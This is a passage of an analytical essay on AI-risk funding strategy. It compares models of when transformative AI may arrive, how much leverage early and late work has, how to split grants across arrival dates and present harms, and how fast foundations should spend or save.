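Work aimed at late arrival is less likely to help if transformative AI arrives early than the reverse. For example, a scholarship that takes ten years to produce results can't be sped up if a laboratory makes a breakthrough. This difference generally favours work aimed at early arrival, but a funder would need to check whether it does so for each project.

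### MacAskill and Taylor's three dates

The philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor tried to estimate leverage in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which they describe as a rough research note. They compare scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, leaving aside how likely each is.

In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American laboratories probably develops transformative AI first, mainly through better software, and AI then improves very quickly. Governments have adopted little AI and have signed no binding agreement about it. People working on safety have plenty of money, partly from investments in AI companies, but too little time to spend most of it well.

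By 2035, China will have a substantial chance of leading, and institutions will have had years to get used to AI at least as capable as that of early 2026. By 2045, China and the United States will be about equally likely to lead. Progress after automation will probably be slower, which might give people time to use human-level AI systems for safety work.

MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of doing good:

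takeover impact = reduction in the risk of AI takeover × value of the future without a takeover

trajectory impact = improvement in that future × probability of avoiding a takeover

The second term in each line is easy to forget. Preventing an AI takeover achieves much less if a small group of people then seizes permanent control, and preventing such a coup achieves nothing if AI takes over anyway.

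They estimate the value of the future without a takeover on a scale from 0, the value after an AI takeover, to 1, the best future people could achieve. They simplify further by counting only the chance of a "near-best" future, which they think requires four things to go right. Each author gave separate figures, and each figure is the chance that a condition is met if those in the rows above it have been met.

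| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people never control nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe does lasting damage | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| People reflect well and trade fairly with those who disagree | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
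| Value of the future | 0.21 / 0.27 / 0.14 | 0.044 / 0.068 / 0.043 |

In the 2027 scenario, Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance of gaining unrivalled power, with a 22% risk of a coup if it does. Taylor gives China a 10% chance, with a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it does. The combined risk is 0.85 × 0.22 + 0.10 × 0.50, or about 24%, which leaves a 76% chance of avoiding both outcomes.

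On Taylor's figures, the future is worth about 30% more if transformative AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027. On MacAskill's, it is worth about 50% more. So someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should concentrate on the 2027 scenario only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.3 points on Taylor's figures, or 1.5 points on MacAskill's.

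The 2045 scenario is worth much less than the 2035 one in both authors' estimates, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045. But Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not the 0.14 given in the note. With this correction, Taylor's 2035 scenario is worth about 75% more than the 2045 one, rather than 93% more.

### Guesses behind the break-even test

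Every percentage in the table is a guess. The authors call the numbers in several rows "illegible guesses", meaning that they can't lay out the reasoning behind them. They add that they could easily have put the early scenario first if they had made the same estimates on another day, and that considering the value of the future matters more than their figures.

Most of the middle scenario's advantage over the early one comes from the last two conditions, which are also the hardest to check. If those two are left out, the future is worth only 4% more with AI arriving in 2035 than in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and 6% more on MacAskill's. A funder who cares about avoiding coups and mass death, but has no opinion about which values would lead to a near-best future, could treat the two scenarios as nearly equal.

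Including probabilities also changes the test a great deal. If early arrival has a 30% chance and middle arrival 40%, early work has to reduce risk by 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the same effort would in 2035 to be the better choice. If the chances are 50% and 30%, early work is better even if it reduces risk by slightly less.

Some forecasters have moved towards the second pair of numbers. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues had thought it very unlikely that AI would speed up progress this much so soon. They now give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

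Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There’s No Time* is slightly more cautious, putting the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Mowshowitz sensibly concludes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows, or if it has no fallback should AI arrive later.

### Different advice for researchers and funders

MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work immediately probably pass the break-even test and should therefore concentrate on early arrival. In 2027 such people would be scarce, nobody could train replacements in time, and few others would be working on the problem.

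They advise funders to focus on arrival dates closer to 2035. It is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year, since new organisations have to hire people who then have to learn the subject. With more time, a funder can build up projects gradually. It might eventually pay for large numbers of AI systems that do research, which would be much easier to expand than a human staff. Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers in 2026 fits this argument.

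Funders may still find useful things to buy for 2027. A laboratory with trained staff may need more computing power, and an advocacy group may be able to double its work within months. The argument applies much more to the last billion spent than to the first million, so it depends on how large the funder is. Whether a large funder should save the rest for later is a separate question.

They think work on trajectory impact, such as preventing AI-assisted coups or helping people judge what is true, has the most leverage if AI arrives late. The chance of avoiding AI takeover is probably higher then, because more people will have worked on safety and progress will probably be slower. They are unsure whether people could also improve the future more if AI arrives late. People would have longer to find good ideas, but those who now have friends at leading AI companies might have little influence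 over a government project, especially one in China.

### Greenblatt's case for early arrival

In a reply to Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that most people working on AI risk should concentrate on early arrival. He thinks it is more neglected, because world leaders and many others will probably join the work if there is more time. Plans for a world like today's can also be more specific, because the leading companies, training methods and politicians are already known. Finally, he considers early arrival more dangerous and thinks that work usually achieves more where the danger is greater.

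He also expects work aimed at early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI arrives late, and work aimed at late arrival to be less useful if AI arrives early. The same carry-over raised the early share from 35% to 59% in the invented example. In the spring of 2026, Greenblatt already gave early dates a high probability, with about a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. He told Patel in a podcast interview that he expected it around 2030 or 2031.

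But companies and governments have already made some of the important decisions, and would make others after AI reaches a milestone, such as who controls the most capable systems. Greenblatt has therefore estimated how "decision importance" is spread over the years. In Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, Trevor Levin of Coefficient Giving multiplies each period's share by a guess at leverage in that period.

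| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage | Share after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The calculation is the same as the one behind the budget rule, with decision importance in place of probability. Leverage mostly determines the shares. Greenblatt puts more importance on the years after 2036 than on any other period, but those years get the smallest share.

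Levin took the leverage figures from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 staff survey, and says they may be completely wrong. If leverage were 1.5 before 2029 and two-thirds after 2036, the first period would get 24% of the effort and the last 28%. The case for concentrating on the next two years therefore depends on the leverage factor of three, which nobody has measured.

Levin imagines someone choosing between an entry-level policy job in January 2027 and a two-year master's degree that would make each later year of work 40% more effective. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the two options would be equal, because five years of work after the degree would be worth seven years without it. Spreading the probability of arrival over many years makes the degree slightly better, and using decision importance makes it clearly better. Once Levin adds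 leverage, the job becomes the better choice, because the student would miss the two most valuable years.

Greenblatt's favourite counterargument is close to MacAskill and Taylor's view of trajectory impact. If much of the work should go towards improving the future rather than preventing AI takeover, and that work has more leverage when AI arrives late, the case for focusing on early arrival is weaker. He doubts both premises but says he is very uncertain.

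### Planning for the whole range

Ord thinks the argument between short and long timelines is mostly a mistake, because the evidence can't support a narrow forecast of either kind. His median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% chance that it arrives between 3 and 100 years from now. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, who is well known for expecting AI early, gave a 10% chance that it would come after 2050 when Ord wrote in March, though his median was 2030.

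In *Broad Timelines*, Ord warns officials against two responses to this uncertainty. One is to choose whichever credible date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and plans as if it won't. The other is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, by which time it will probably be too late to do much.

Ord wants governments to do more to prepare for early arrival, but thinks people already working on AI risk may be doing too little to prepare for late arrival. Founding a research field, training students or rising through a government department can take five years or more and then bring benefits for decades. A book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. Ord saw about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI would arrive before then, so the book would keep 80% of its expected value.

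That discount is smaller than many people would expect, but it leaves out what the author could have done instead. Suppose a book that came out in time would do 100 units of good, while a quicker project would normally do 60, but 180 if AI arrives within five years. The project's expected value is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 180 = 84, slightly more than the book's 80. If early arrival had a 50% chance, as Greenblatt's forecast implies, the book's expected value would fall to 50 and the project's would rise to 120. Ord does mention that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

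Late arrival would also change which plans make sense. Ord points out that by 2035 there could be different leading companies, much higher unemployment, a stronger Chinese chip industry and far more public anger about AI. A funder preparing for that world should spend less on work tailored to today's companies and politicians, and consider policies that seem impossible now.

Forecasts can change faster than these projects can. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid 2028 during that quarter. A funder can't redesign a five-year training programme every three months, but it can review the balance of its new grants once or twice a year.

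Some projects need no such review. Elmore (2025) argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most changes in timelines don't affect what people should do if their plan is strong enough. Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on frontier development, and counts a pause as such a plan. The point is sound for measures that would help for almost any arrival date of transformative AI, such as better protection for hospitals.

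### Who should prepare for which date?

Two people with the same forecast can sensibly prepare for different arrival dates. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests that staff at leading AI companies and officials in key posts should concentrate on very early arrival, while secondary-school students should prepare for later. Policy inside AI companies can matter almost immediately. Work on American government policy can be useful for nearly any arrival date, but Delaney thinks policy in China or in smaller powers matters more if transformative AI arrives later.

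The invented weights of 0.45 for early arrival, 0.52 for middle and 0.30 for late show why this works. Suppose a company's safety engineer can do 10, 8 and 5 units of useful work for the three periods. Multiplying by the weights gives 4.5, 4.2 and 1.5, so the engineer should work on early arrival. A student who could do almost nothing now, but 5 units by the middle period and 10 by the late one, has weighted values of about 0, 2.6 and 3.0, and should prepare for late arrival. One person's time is too small a part of the total to reduce returns much, so each person can specialise while the community's effort stays spread over all three periods.

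Delaney suggests that the community lean slightly towards early arrival by aiming at around the 30th percentile of the forecast, the date by which transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving. He gives two reasons that Greenblatt does not. First, people who think catastrophe is fairly unlikely may also think that most of the danger lies in unusually early arrival. Second, people who prepare for an early date can change course if nothing happens, but they can't recover lost time if they prepare for a late date and AI arrives sooner.

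Delaney also gives reasons to put more effort into late arrival. Many people in the field are young and will have more influence later, and a future American government might be more willing to regulate. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may decide that the only real hope is a late arrival, and work on that scenario.

### Why a donor's portfolio differs from an investor's

People often call a spread of grants a portfolio, but donors and investors diversify for different reasons. Someone saving for retirement diversifies because losing half their savings would hurt more than gaining the same amount would help, and they will accept a lower average return to avoid that loss.

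A donor who cares only about total results has no reason to diversify just to reduce the risk of failure. If one grant will certainly prevent 100 deaths and another has a 1% chance of preventing 10,000, both prevent 100 deaths on average. Rejecting the second because it will probably fail would put the donor's peace of mind ahead of the people it might save. This donor diversifies because returns diminish. The first containment team at a laboratory might find the worst faults, and a second team would mostly find the same ones.

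The mix of total spending across all donors therefore matters, rather than each donor's own mix. Suppose other donors have already put $50 million into preparing for early arrival, $30 million into middle arrival and $10 million into late arrival. With the invented weights and logarithmic returns, the next dollar does more than three times as much good in the late scenario as in the early one. A new donor with $10 million should put about $8 million into late arrival, $2 million into middle arrival and nothing into early arrival. This would make the field's spending better balanced, even though the donor's own grants would look badly unbalanced.

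The advice is hard to follow because nobody seems to know how much effort currently goes towards each arrival date. Ord thinks the field may be betting too heavily on early arrival but admits that the full range of its work is hard to see. Levin suspects the balance may already be close to right. Delaney suggests that someone count the effort going towards each date, which would be more useful to a new donor than another small adjustment to the forecast.

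Moral uncertainty can be another reason to diversify. A donor might be unsure whether preventing extinction matters more than helping the worst-off people alive today. Averaging the two views would not by itself require a split, because with constant returns one use of the money would still come out ahead. To justify a split, the donor would have to decide that each view deserves some control over the budget, perhaps in proportion to how convincing it seems. That is a judgement about fairness between moral views and does not depend on the variance of the results.

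### Adding present harms

MacAskill and Taylor, Greenblatt, Ord and Delaney all mainly compare ways to prevent AI catastrophe or improve the long-run future. None of their calculations includes biased hiring software or chatbots that encourage self-harm, so a legislature that followed their advice would still not know how much to give its employment regulator.

Adding present harms would require a common scale. Officials can count dollars lost to fraud and deaths by suicide, but MacAskill and Taylor's scale uses fractions of the best possible future. The evidence doesn't establish a rate for converting between these units, so the funder would have to choose one and defend it.

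If returns are logarithmic, the funder could make that choice by comparing the good done by doubling all spending on present harms with the good done by doubling all spending on catastrophic risk.

| Good from doubling present-harms spending, relative to doubling catastrophic-risk spending | Share for present harms |
|---|---|
| One-tenth as much | 9% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| The same | 50% |
| Twice as much | 67% |

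On this model, the 18.5-to-1 ratio between the philanthropic totals for 2026 would be right only if doubling the present-harms money did about 5% as much good as doubling the larger total. No single donor chose that ratio, so we can't infer anyone's beliefs from it. But someone who thinks the figure is closer to 50% has a reason to give to present harms next.

The model would also need to account for time differently. A rule against biased hiring does good every year once it takes effect, whether or not transformative AI ever arrives. Suppose, for simplicity, that its benefits stop on arrival, and that arrival is one, nine or nineteen years away, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The rule's expected useful life is then 9.6 years. If the probabilities change to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it falls to 7 years. More than half of those years come from the late scenario in both cases, so people who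 expect transformative AI to arrive late have an extra reason to invest in reducing present harms. Under the first forecast, a rule that takes three years to come into force loses a quarter of its value.

Some spending on present harms also reduces catastrophic risk. An office that investigates both chatbot deaths and escaped agents might be one example. If a tenth of each dollar spent on present harms also counts as useful work in each of the three arrival scenarios, a funder who would otherwise give present harms 33% should give them 48%. This increase is justified only if the spending does reduce catastrophic risk, and checking a lender's scoring formula would probably do almost nothing to reduce it.

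A government's duty to correct its own errors doesn't fit easily into any of these calculations. The government should pay for those corrections first, then divide the rest of the budget among the remaining present harms and the three arrival dates.

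## Should funders spend now or save for later?

A donor who knows which arrival date to prepare for still has to decide when to give the money. If $100 million earns 5% a year above inflation, it becomes $163 million in ten years, and by then the donor will know much more about which safety methods work. But if transformative AI arrives in three years, most of that money won't have been spent in time to help. Models built for AI risk mostly favour spending between 5% and 35% of capital a year, which is faster than funders spent in 2022. These models depend on guesses about how much useful work money can buy quickly.

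### The patient philanthropist

The economist Philip Trammell developed the best-known case for saving. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, begins with the textbook problem of someone who spends a fixed fortune alone. The best plan is to spend the same share of the remaining money every year:

share = (r × γ − r + δ) ÷ γ

Here r is the investment return, δ is the rate at which the spender discounts the future, and γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value. With logarithmic returns, γ is 1 and the share is δ. If a fortune earns 5% a year, a donor who discounts by 0.5% a year should spend 0.5% of it annually and it will keep growing, while a donor who discounts by 8% should spend 8% and run it down.

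Trammell then adds a second donor who supports the same cause but is less patient. In the simplest equilibrium, the patient donor spends nothing at first. The impatient donor is already paying for current work, so the patient donor's money will do more good after the impatient donor's runs out. For a small patient donor in a field of impatient ones, a law that forced steady payouts would be almost as bad as confiscation.

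The discount rate must also include the chance that the money becomes useless. Suppose transformative AI has a constant 10% chance of arriving each year, and grants achieve nothing after it arrives. Even a donor who values every generation equally should then discount by 10% a year and, with logarithmic returns, spend 10% of their money each year. For such donors, the AI timeline largely determines how fast to spend. Many donors in this field value generations equally. Trammell cites a survey of the effective altruism community in which 44% of 377 respondents gave no extra weight to earlier benefits.

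### What kind of work should come first?

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord argued that timing matters for people's work as well as their money. His main reason for delay was "nearsightedness". Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that AI works quite differently, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought that specific research might be worth less than a tenth as much if people did it too early.

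Recruiting, training and choosing the right direction could be worth ten times as much if done early, because they improve all later work. Ord also allowed for research with many stages that must be done in order, which has to start early even if the problem is still unclear.

Ord based this advice on a survey that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, so he expected 25 to 35 years to prepare. By the same reasoning, someone who now expects it by 2030 should reverse most of the advice, because few new recruits would have time to become useful.

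Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do specific research sooner. If AI comes late, many people will have worked on safety by then, but if it comes soon, only today's researchers can help. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of total effort, so each extra unit of work does less good as the total grows. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the following 50:

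value of work for early arrival ÷ value of work for late arrival = relative probability × relative relevance of today's work × (total effort if late ÷ total effort if early)

He asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3, so work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as work on late arrival, even though early arrival seemed much less likely. In a second version, which assumed that work done today attracts more work later, work on late arrival was about one and a half times as valuable.

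The individual estimates varied so much that the first answer could be anything from 0.1 to about 150. But forecasts have changed since 2015. If early and late arrival were equally likely and the other medians stayed the same, the first version would favour early arrival by 15 to 1 and the second by 3 to 1.

### Cook and Corlouer's model

Neither paper gives a spending rate for a fund that could grow in the meantime. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, calculated one by imagining a single funder who controls all the money meant for AI risk. Each year the funder can buy research, buy influence over AI developers and governments, or save. With their best guesses filled in, the three stocks change as follows:

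change in money = return × money − research spending − influence spending

change in research = (research spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × research

change in influence = c × (influence spending)^0.2 × (influence)^0.3 − 0.25 × influence

The powers of 0.3 and 0.2 on spending represent diminishing returns. Doubling research spending in a year buys only 23% more research. If $100 million buys one unit of research in a year, spending that amount in each of two years buys 2 units, while spending $200 million in one year and nothing in the next buys 1.23. This is why even a funder in a hurry does not spend everything at once.

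The last term in the second and third lines represents decay. Influence loses half its value in under three years, as staff move on and new companies take the lead, while research takes about 23 years to lose half its value. The factor c is the influence a dollar buys compared with 2015. It falls as other groups compete for developers' attention, until influence costs 50 times as much as it did at the start. Having influence also makes further influence cheaper, because people listen to those they already trust.

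Research and influence then combine into preparedness:

preparedness = (0.6 × research^0.3 + 0.4 × influence^0.3)^(1 ÷ 0.3)

A funder with excellent research and no influence is poorly prepared, because no developer may use the research. An S-shaped curve turns preparedness into a chance that AGI goes well:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−steepness × (preparedness − midpoint)))

(The published appendix omits the "1 ÷", but the description makes clear that the curve is the usual one.) Finally, the model weights the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives in that year, discounts it by 2% a year for other disasters, and adds up the results:

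objective = sum over all years of probability of arrival × chance of success × e^(−0.02 × years from now)

A computer searches for the spending schedule that maximizes this total. The table gives the average share of capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets are the improvement over a fixed schedule of 2% on research and 2% on influence.

| Chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022 | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
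|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (easy) | 25% (+38%) | 18% (+18%) | 15% (+12%) |
| 10% (medium) | 30% (+39%) | 12% (+15%) | 10% (+12%) |
| 4% (hard) | 35% (+12%) | 6–8% (+6%) | 5–9% (+2%) |

The bottom row shows ranges because the paper's text gives different figures in different places. The improvements are proportional, so a gain of 15% would raise a 30% chance of success to 34.5%. At the time, Cook and Corlouer thought the field was spending at most 3% of its capital a year.

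### Why a hard problem can favour saving

A harder problem calls for faster spending if AGI is likely to arrive by 2030, but slower spending if it is likely to arrive in 2040 or 2050. The reversal occurs because the curve relating preparedness to the chance of success is S-shaped and nearly flat at the bottom. A funder who starts with a 4% chance of success therefore gains very little from the first units of preparedness, while an extra unit adds about 6.5 times as much at a 50% chance.

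If AGI will probably arrive late, spending early on a hard problem gives almost no protection against AGI arriving next year, and some of the research and most of the influence will decay before they matter. Saved money grows in the meantime and can later fund work at the stage where additional spending adds the most protection. If AGI will probably arrive early, funders have no time to save, so their only hope is to make as much progress as possible now.

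This result depends heavily on the shape of the curve, which nobody has measured. If a few cheap measures, such as cutting test environments off from the internet, prevent many disasters, the first dollars do the most good and there is little reason to wait.

### A warning shortly before arrival

Cook and Corlouer also asked what would happen if funders learned for certain that AGI was about to arrive. A six-month warning in which they could spend 10% of their money raised the objective by 36%, and a one-year warning in which they could spend 20% raised it by 56%.

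In the model, the prospect of a warning makes it best to spend more beforehand rather than keep a large reserve. The size of the reserve also matters fairly little, because Cook and Corlouer assumed that a warning would bring panic, secrecy and a shortage of qualified people. Under those conditions, doubling research spending buys only about 3.5% more research. Most of the benefit comes from having a warning and being ready to act on it. A funder might therefore do better to pay for reliable tests of approaching AGI and a rehearsed emergency plan than to hold back another billion dollars.

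### How far to trust the percentages

The model has about 40 adjustable inputs. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes thinking about each, "sometimes no more". When he drew nearly all of them at random from wide ranges, the best fixed spending rate was only 4–6% a year. The best schedule with one rate change was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Those results used few samples, but they support slower spending than the 35% in the table. The low end, 4%, is no higher than the fixed schedule that Cook and Corlouer had used as a poor alternative, though it is still above what funders were spending.

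In a simpler model by the researcher Michael Dickens, optimal spending is even lower. A funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research, without knowing the total needed to make AGI safe. If the median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2050, spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is ten years away, the funder spends 5% a year for the first decade and 1–2% a year after that. If it is a century away, the funder spends nothing for the first 50 years.

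The rates are lower mainly because Dickens's funder still values money left over after AGI arrives safely, since it can be spent on other good things. In Cook and Corlouer's model, leftover money is worthless. An earlier draft of Dickens's model made the same assumption, and its funder spent a much larger share of the budget each decade, sometimes all of it. Dickens also assumes that a funder can turn any amount of money into research instantly. Such a funder would have less reason to start early than one who has to recruit and train people.

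A foundation that works only on AI risk should probably follow Cook and Corlouer on this point. One that also buys malaria nets has other uses for the money it has left, but it would still need to believe that the money will be useful in a world with superintelligence, where malaria might already have been cured.

Cook's follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimates how much a funder loses by planning for the wrong AGI date, comparing forecasts with medians of 2027 and 2039. For a problem of medium difficulty, a funder who was nearly certain of the later forecast and correctly switched to the earlier one would gain 35–40%. Correctly switching the other way would gain about 20%. For a hard problem, the worst mistake is instead to be sure that AGI is close and spend money that would have been needed later.

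### Lost capital and faster giving

Saved money can disappear. Cook and Corlouer counted $32.3 billion of wealth in the effective altruism community, of which they assigned about $4 billion to AI risk. More than half of the total, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed in November 2022, a month after they published. By their figures, a funder who starts with half as much money has a 31% lower discounted chance of success. This reduction is about twice the benefit of perfect timing in the medium case with a 2040 median.

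The version with random inputs, which Cook added at the end of that November, allows capital to shrink. But the lesson from FTX is about the risk of having so much of a field's money in one asset, more than about average returns. Much of the new money for AI safety depends on the value of AI companies. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* warns that a fall in AI shares would shrink the budget for outside scrutiny just as the case for that scrutiny grew stronger.

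In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter had got an estimate of 10% from Claude and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that the loss might not matter much, because safety money is worth less if AI has stalled. That is a reasonable defence of holding AI shares if slower progress causes the crash, but it fails if shares fall for another reason, such as a government shutting down one company in favour of a rival, and capabilities keep improving.

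Donors have nevertheless started to spend faster. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz had about $21 billion in late 2025, not counting some money in donor-advised funds. They gave away more than $600 million in the 2025 fiscal year, roughly 3% of that total. They wanted to give the fortune away quickly, but it kept growing. TNW reports that Coefficient Giving, which distributes most of their grants, was on track to give $2 billion in 2026, nearly 10% of the $21 billion.

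The spending rate on AI alone depends on how much of their fortune the donors intend for it. Cook and Corlouer treated a sixth as the minimum in 2022. At that share, $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 is about 29% of the money intended for AI, near the top of their range. If the share is half, the rate is about 10%. The true rates are lower because some of those grants cover several years, but it is no longer obvious that this funder is spending too slowly.

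At the other extreme, the OpenAI Foundation pledged $1 billion for 2026, less than 1% of its capital. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion that March, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The foundation gave away only $7.6 million in 2024, so it could hardly have reached 5%, or $6.5 billion, in its first year of large grants.

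### When people are scarcer than money

All these models treat money as the scarce resource, but by 2026 Coefficient Giving was shorter of people than of money. It was looking for grantmakers and for people to start new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* tells prospective founders that there are "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

Saving money does not solve a shortage of people, because nobody can store this year's work for later. Suppose a research group has 20 good people and can grow by at most 50% a year without lowering its standards. If a donor starts paying for growth now, the group can reach about 67 people in three years. If the donor waits three years and then offers twice as much, the group still has 20 people and can hire only ten more the next year. Money for growth has to come early even if most of the research happens later.

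Cook and Corlouer's second model fits this situation better. It tracks capacity, such as skills, staff and trust, instead of money. Capacity grows when people invest in it and shrinks when they use it up on urgent work. If the median date for AGI's arrival is 2030, the best strategy in the model is to use 5–10% of capacity a year on work that helps immediately. If the median is 2040 or later, the best strategy is to use at most about 3% and put the rest into growth. But the model gives almost no weight to AGI arriving within the next few years, and Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that giving this more weight would raise the rate of early use. The model is therefore a poor guide for someone who thinks AGI is quite likely to arrive in 2027 or 2028.

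Another reason to give early is that much more money may be coming. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Anthropic has since done so. Only part of that money would go to AI safety, but even a modest part could reduce how much research each extra dollar buys. If the field's research spending tripled from one year to the next, Cook and Corlouer's power of 0.3 implies that an extra dollar would buy more than twice as much research in the first year as in the second. A funder who waited could not make up the difference by investing the dollar, because no ordinary investment returns over 100% in a year.

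*Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) gives this advice to individual donors, but acknowledges that the new donors might prefer other causes. An existing funder who had already spent everything would then have nothing left for work the newcomers ignored. A funder could limit that risk by paying early for projects that many donors would want to expand, such as training programmes, and keeping some money for unpopular ones.

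Waiting is still sensible when the only proposals left are weak. A funder gains nothing by funding them to meet a spending target, and bad grants use up reviewers' time and can draw capable people away from better projects. The funder should instead spend some of the money on finding founders and grantmakers, and let the rest earn interest until there are good projects to fund.

### Present harms

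The case for saving is usually weaker for present harms. *Effective Altruism Spending Strategies* recommends, as a general rule, giving early to a cause whose discount rate is higher than the return on investments. That rate can be very high for a harm that continues until stopped. Suppose a faulty benefits system wrongly rejects 1,000 people a year, and a lawsuit that would fix it costs $1 million. Waiting a year earns the funder $50,000 at 5%, but another 1,000 people lose their payments. Waiting makes sense only if preventing each wrongful rejection is worth less than $50.

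Victims who are compensated directly can decide better than a foundation whether to spend the money or invest it. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor giving $10 billion to poor people, who could put it in the same index fund that a patient donor would have used. At 7% a year, it would grow to nearly $9 trillion in a century, whoever invested it. If the recipients would rather spend the money on a roof or school fees, they evidently value it more now. The same is true of someone who has lost their savings to a voice-cloning scam and would rather spend the compensation than invest it.

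Holding back money meant for present harms is easier to defend when the remedy is unproven. A foundation that doubts whether bias audits work could pay for a trial this year and save the larger grant until the results are in. Even then, it may be better to spend some of the money early. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, explains that Coefficient's modelling favours smooth funding for global health. Coefficient expects much more money from other donors soon, so it is giving more now, while saving a life costs less and charities still need time to expand. Legal aid groups and consumer organisations also need time to hire before they can use large grants.

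Public agencies can seldom save. An American agency with one-year funding generally loses whatever it has not committed by the end of that year, so the EEOC could not save part of its 2026 budget in the hope of finding better ways to audit hiring software in 2030. It can still invest by training investigators, building tools they will use for years, or bringing a case that sets a precedent. A legislature that wants money ready for an AI emergency would have to create a separate reserve that does not expire and decide in advance who may spend it.
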